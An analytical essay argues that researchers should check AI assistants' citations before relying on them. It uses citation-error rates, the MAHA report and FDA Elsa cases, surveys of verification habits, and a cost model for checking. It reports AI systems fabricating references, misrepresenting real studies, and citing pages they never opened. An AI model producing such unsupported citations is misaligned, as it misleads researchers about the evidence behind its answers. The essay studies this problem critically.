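A researcher with an answer from an assistant can use it as it stands or test it first, which takes time. The argument for testing first has five premises:

1. Output that rests on evidence looks the same as output that doesn't.
2. Errors are frequent enough to matter, given how much researchers use assistants.
3. Some errors are costly, and some spread.
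4. People who read the output in the ordinary way miss many of them.
5. Scores for final answers don't measure how well the evidence supports those answers.

Therefore, people should test an assistant's claims against the evidence before they rely on them.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that testing a claim is less burdensome than the errors it prevents, which is true of only some claims.

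### Whether unsupported output looks different

Zhang and Li's tendon experiment supports the premise most clearly, because an agent that ignores the data can write the same report as one that uses them. In the OpenBioRQ audit, Jeong found no detectable link between whether an answer contained a non-supporting citation and whether it was otherwise grounded in real evidence. The audit could have missed a weak link, but a reader shouldn't assume that every citation in a generally well-sourced answer is sound.

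A fabricated citation's appearance misleads only readers who don't look it up, and even without a search, a specialist may wonder why they haven't heard of a supposedly important trial. The premise therefore applies only to what a reader can tell from the text alone.

### Forty citations

Suppose an agent writes a report with 40 citations, and each one goes wrong independently of the others with probability *p*. Then

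chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰,

and the expected number of errors is 40*p*. The rates from Jeong's audit give these results:

| Fault | Rate | Expected number in 40 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 0.7% | 0.3 | 25% |
| Non-supporting, lower estimate | 10.6% | 4.2 | 98.9% |
| Non-supporting, higher estimate | 15.9% | 6.4 | 99.9% |

So three in four reports would contain no fabricated references, but almost every report would have some citations, typically four to six, that don't support their claims.

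Real errors are not independent. They are concentrated in fewer reports, which lowers the chance that a given report has an error without changing the expected numbers of errors. For example, if fabricated references always came in pairs, the 25% chance would fall to about 13%.

Scientists use these systems heavily. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and nearly half reported using AI every day. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

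The Lancet audit found fabricated references in few published papers, which is the best reason to doubt the premise. But the audit didn't check whether citations supported the claims they were attached to, and Hosseini told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are the "bigger and more important problem".

### Two cases in the US government

In May 2025, the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, which cited more than 500 sources. *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, an investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, found that seven of them appeared not to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, whom the report listed as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, said she hadn't written it.

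The report also misused real studies. It cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review only compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) counts four invented titles and three misrepresented papers among the seven. Some of the web addresses contained "oaicite", a string that users have reported seeing in ChatGPT's output, but officials did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not affect the substance of the report.

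The corrections only partly support this. For the figures on adolescent anxiety and depression, the government found a real source with similar numbers. But the original report had stated that 25–40% of mild asthma cases were "overprescribed", citing a paper that doesn't exist. The corrected version gives no figure and says only that there is evidence of overprescription.

The second case is Elsa, a chatbot the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in June 2025 to speed up its work. In July, three employees told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

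An FDA reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies that cite FDA guidance, because Elsa made guidance up. One piece of invented guidance was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. Elsa had no internet connection or access to agency files, so it couldn't have looked up the guidance.

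The Department of Health and Human Services told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied partly on people who had never used the current version. It also told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

Neither case shows harm to a patient. The FDA staff in the guidance example noticed the problem, and the known harm was their lost time. Topaz has said that his group did not follow patients and can't measure any harm from fabricated references. Many of those references are incidental to a paper's findings. The evidence for this premise therefore mostly shows wasted work, public corrections and claims that nobody can trace.

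There is better evidence that errors spread. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million citations in papers on AI and computer security and found the same invalid reference in as many as 16 papers. Those references are already in print, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

### The expert who had checked

Topaz began studying fabricated references after he missed one in a commentary of his own. In a June 2026 interview with Lin Zichen of *National Business Daily*, he said he had used an AI chatbot to polish the commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked all the citations. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor questioned one of them. The chatbot had added it, and the paper it cited didn't exist.

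He doesn't explain how he missed it. The chatbot may have added it while revising a draft he had already checked.

Most people probably check less carefully. For *The Verification Gap*, Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 373 medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, recruited through social media. Of these, 59.2% usually didn't verify AI output before using it, 31.6% verified only selected parts and 1.3% verified nearly everything. People with formal research training were no more likely to verify than those without it.

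The 59.2% figure may be too high. These people chose a single answer stating both that they used AI mainly to save time and effort and that they usually didn't verify its output. Someone who strongly agreed with the first part might have chosen it without thinking much about the second. In the same survey, 93.8% said they had checked AI information and found it wrong, so nearly all respondents must check sometimes.

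Sajjad and colleagues also asked people what they would do after finding one fabricated reference in an AI-written text. More than half (54.2%) said they would remove it and keep the rest, while 26.5% would verify everything else before using it. Removing only the known fake is risky because fabricated references cluster. Affected papers in the Lancet audit averaged 1.4 fabricated references. If the references had been scattered at random, almost all of those papers would have had just one.

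In contrast, a smaller survey by Park, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, found that 77% of responding medical students and residents at one institution in Illinois said they verified AI references most of the time or always. Only 49 of the 347 eligible people replied, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

People may also overstate how much they check. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 86.7% said they verify references, but 41.5% admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who reviewed papers, 23 didn't check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The respondents were not specifically biomedical researchers.

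Records of what people do in a chatbot avoid this problem but miss any checking done elsewhere, such as a PubMed search in another window. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, more than for any other chatbot tested. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT by asking it to clarify, check or revise something.

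Ordinary reading does catch some errors, as the editor of Topaz's commentary showed. But it depends on someone happening to doubt the right reference.

### What a score for the answer leaves out

Zhang and Li found that evidence-grounded accuracy can be far below ordinary accuracy, and a similar gap can appear between the accuracy of answers and that of their citations. Ahn describes a test by Ferber and colleagues of an agent that advised on 20 fictional cancer patients. They divided its responses into 245 parts, of which 223 (91.0%) were clinically correct. Of its 257 references, 194 (75.5%) matched the statements they accompanied. The two percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared exactly, but anyone who knew only the 91.0% would have expected more of the references to match.

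An agent's accuracy on a test is a reason to trust it on routine questions that resemble the test. If it is right 91% of the time on cases like a doctor's own, the doctor could reasonably argue that the correct answer is what matters, even when a citation is poor. Test accuracy is a weaker reason for trust in research, where the question may be too new for the agent to have learned the answer in training.

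The premise also applies only to tests that grade just the answer. Ahn recommends that evaluations also cover the agent's choice of tools, the match between claims and citations, its willingness to abstain, and how much work it leaves for people. A good score on this broader kind of test would be evidence about an assistant's citations in general, but not about any particular citation.

### People make mistakes too

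Baethge and Jergas estimate that about one in six quotations in medical papers is wrong, and authors don't always read what they cite. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) repeats a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury, based on how misprints spread, that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. That estimate is probably too high, because an author can copy a reference and still read the paper.

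If people and assistants made equally many mistakes, that would be a reason to check both. Comparing them is more useful for setting the standard, since it would be unreasonable to reject an assistant for an error rate that journals have tolerated in human authors for decades. But an assistant can produce 40 cited claims in minutes, and the person who signs the paper may have read none of the sources. A human author who has read them can at least explain why each one is cited.

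### Newer models and better search

Newer models make fewer errors. But even if the non-supporting rate fell to a tenth of Jeong's estimates, or 1.1% to 1.6%, a report with 40 citations would still have a 35% to 47% chance of containing at least one non-supporting citation. That risk might be acceptable for background reading, but not for a clinical guideline.

People may also check less as they come to trust the systems more. Ahn cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show which caused the other. But if trust does reduce checking, people will lose some of the benefit of better models.

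Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from tools that retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. He concluded that such tools almost never invent references. The remaining faults are small errors copied from the source index and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

The second fault may arise partly because agents cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Luna opened 9–19% of the links it cited and OpenAI's Sol opened 16–30%, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 opened less than 4%. Search results contain some text from each page, which may be enough to support a simple claim but is less likely to include a study's limitations or the patients it excluded.

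### What checking costs

In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, AI saved scientists an average of nearly seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only those who reported a net saving, so it overstates the benefit to scientists as a whole. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of these scientists spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The scientists estimated their own savings, and they came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

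Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as experiments and validation. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved this way. These later stages include laboratory work and data collection, so the figure doesn't mean that checking citations is the main bottleneck for most of them.

A quarter of seven hours is an hour and 45 minutes. If reading enough of a paper to judge one claim takes ten minutes, that is enough time to check about ten citations. Checking all 40 citations in the earlier example would take six hours and 40 minutes, nearly the whole week's saving. Checking everything by hand can therefore cancel the benefit of using an assistant.

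Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on what a missed error would cost. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *p* the chance that the citation is faulty and *h* the cost of missing the fault, measured in time. If the check always finds the fault, it pays when

*h* > *c*/*p*.

If checking a citation takes ten minutes, then at Jeong's rates of non-supporting citations, checking is worthwhile when *h*, the time lost by relying on an unsupported claim, exceeds about 63 to 94 minutes. An unsupported claim that leads a laboratory to spend a month on experiments wastes far more time than that, while one in private notes probably wastes less.

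Fabricated references are rarer, so the same ten-minute check would save time overall only if each one wasted more than about 24 hours. But software can look up a reference in seconds, and if a lookup takes five seconds, the threshold drops to 12 minutes.

Automated checking still leaves some work for people. Xu and colleagues used software to narrow 2.2 million citations to 2,530 suspicious ones, which 16 people then needed about a month to review. These were the hardest cases, and each had more than one reviewer.

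### Which checks need an expert

In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz described the existence check as a yes-or-no lookup in four databases that cover more than 250 million works. He thinks it unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference, and wants publishers to run the check before peer review. Researchers seem willing to accept this. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70.2% strongly supported automatic reference checks at submission, and only 3.2% opposed them.

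Other checks can be only partly automated:

| Question | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reference real and correct? | Look up every entry, compare its details and check for retraction | Review the flagged entries, which rarely takes an expert |
| Does the paper support the claim? | Use an LLM judge to pick out doubtful citations | Read the paper and judge whether its design and patients fit the claim |
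| Did the database return everything? | Compare the number of records with the total | Decide whether it was the right database and search |
| Do the report's numbers come from the analysis? | Match each number and its label to a result file | Decide whether the method suits the question |
| Does the answer depend on the evidence? | Run the agent again on altered data | Choose the alteration and work out how the answer should change |

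The software checks should run on the final text, because a chatbot can add a reference during the last round of editing. An expert's time is best spent on the claims that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. If eight of the 40 citations support such claims, reading those papers would take 80 minutes at ten minutes each. At Jeong's rates, about one of the eight would fail.
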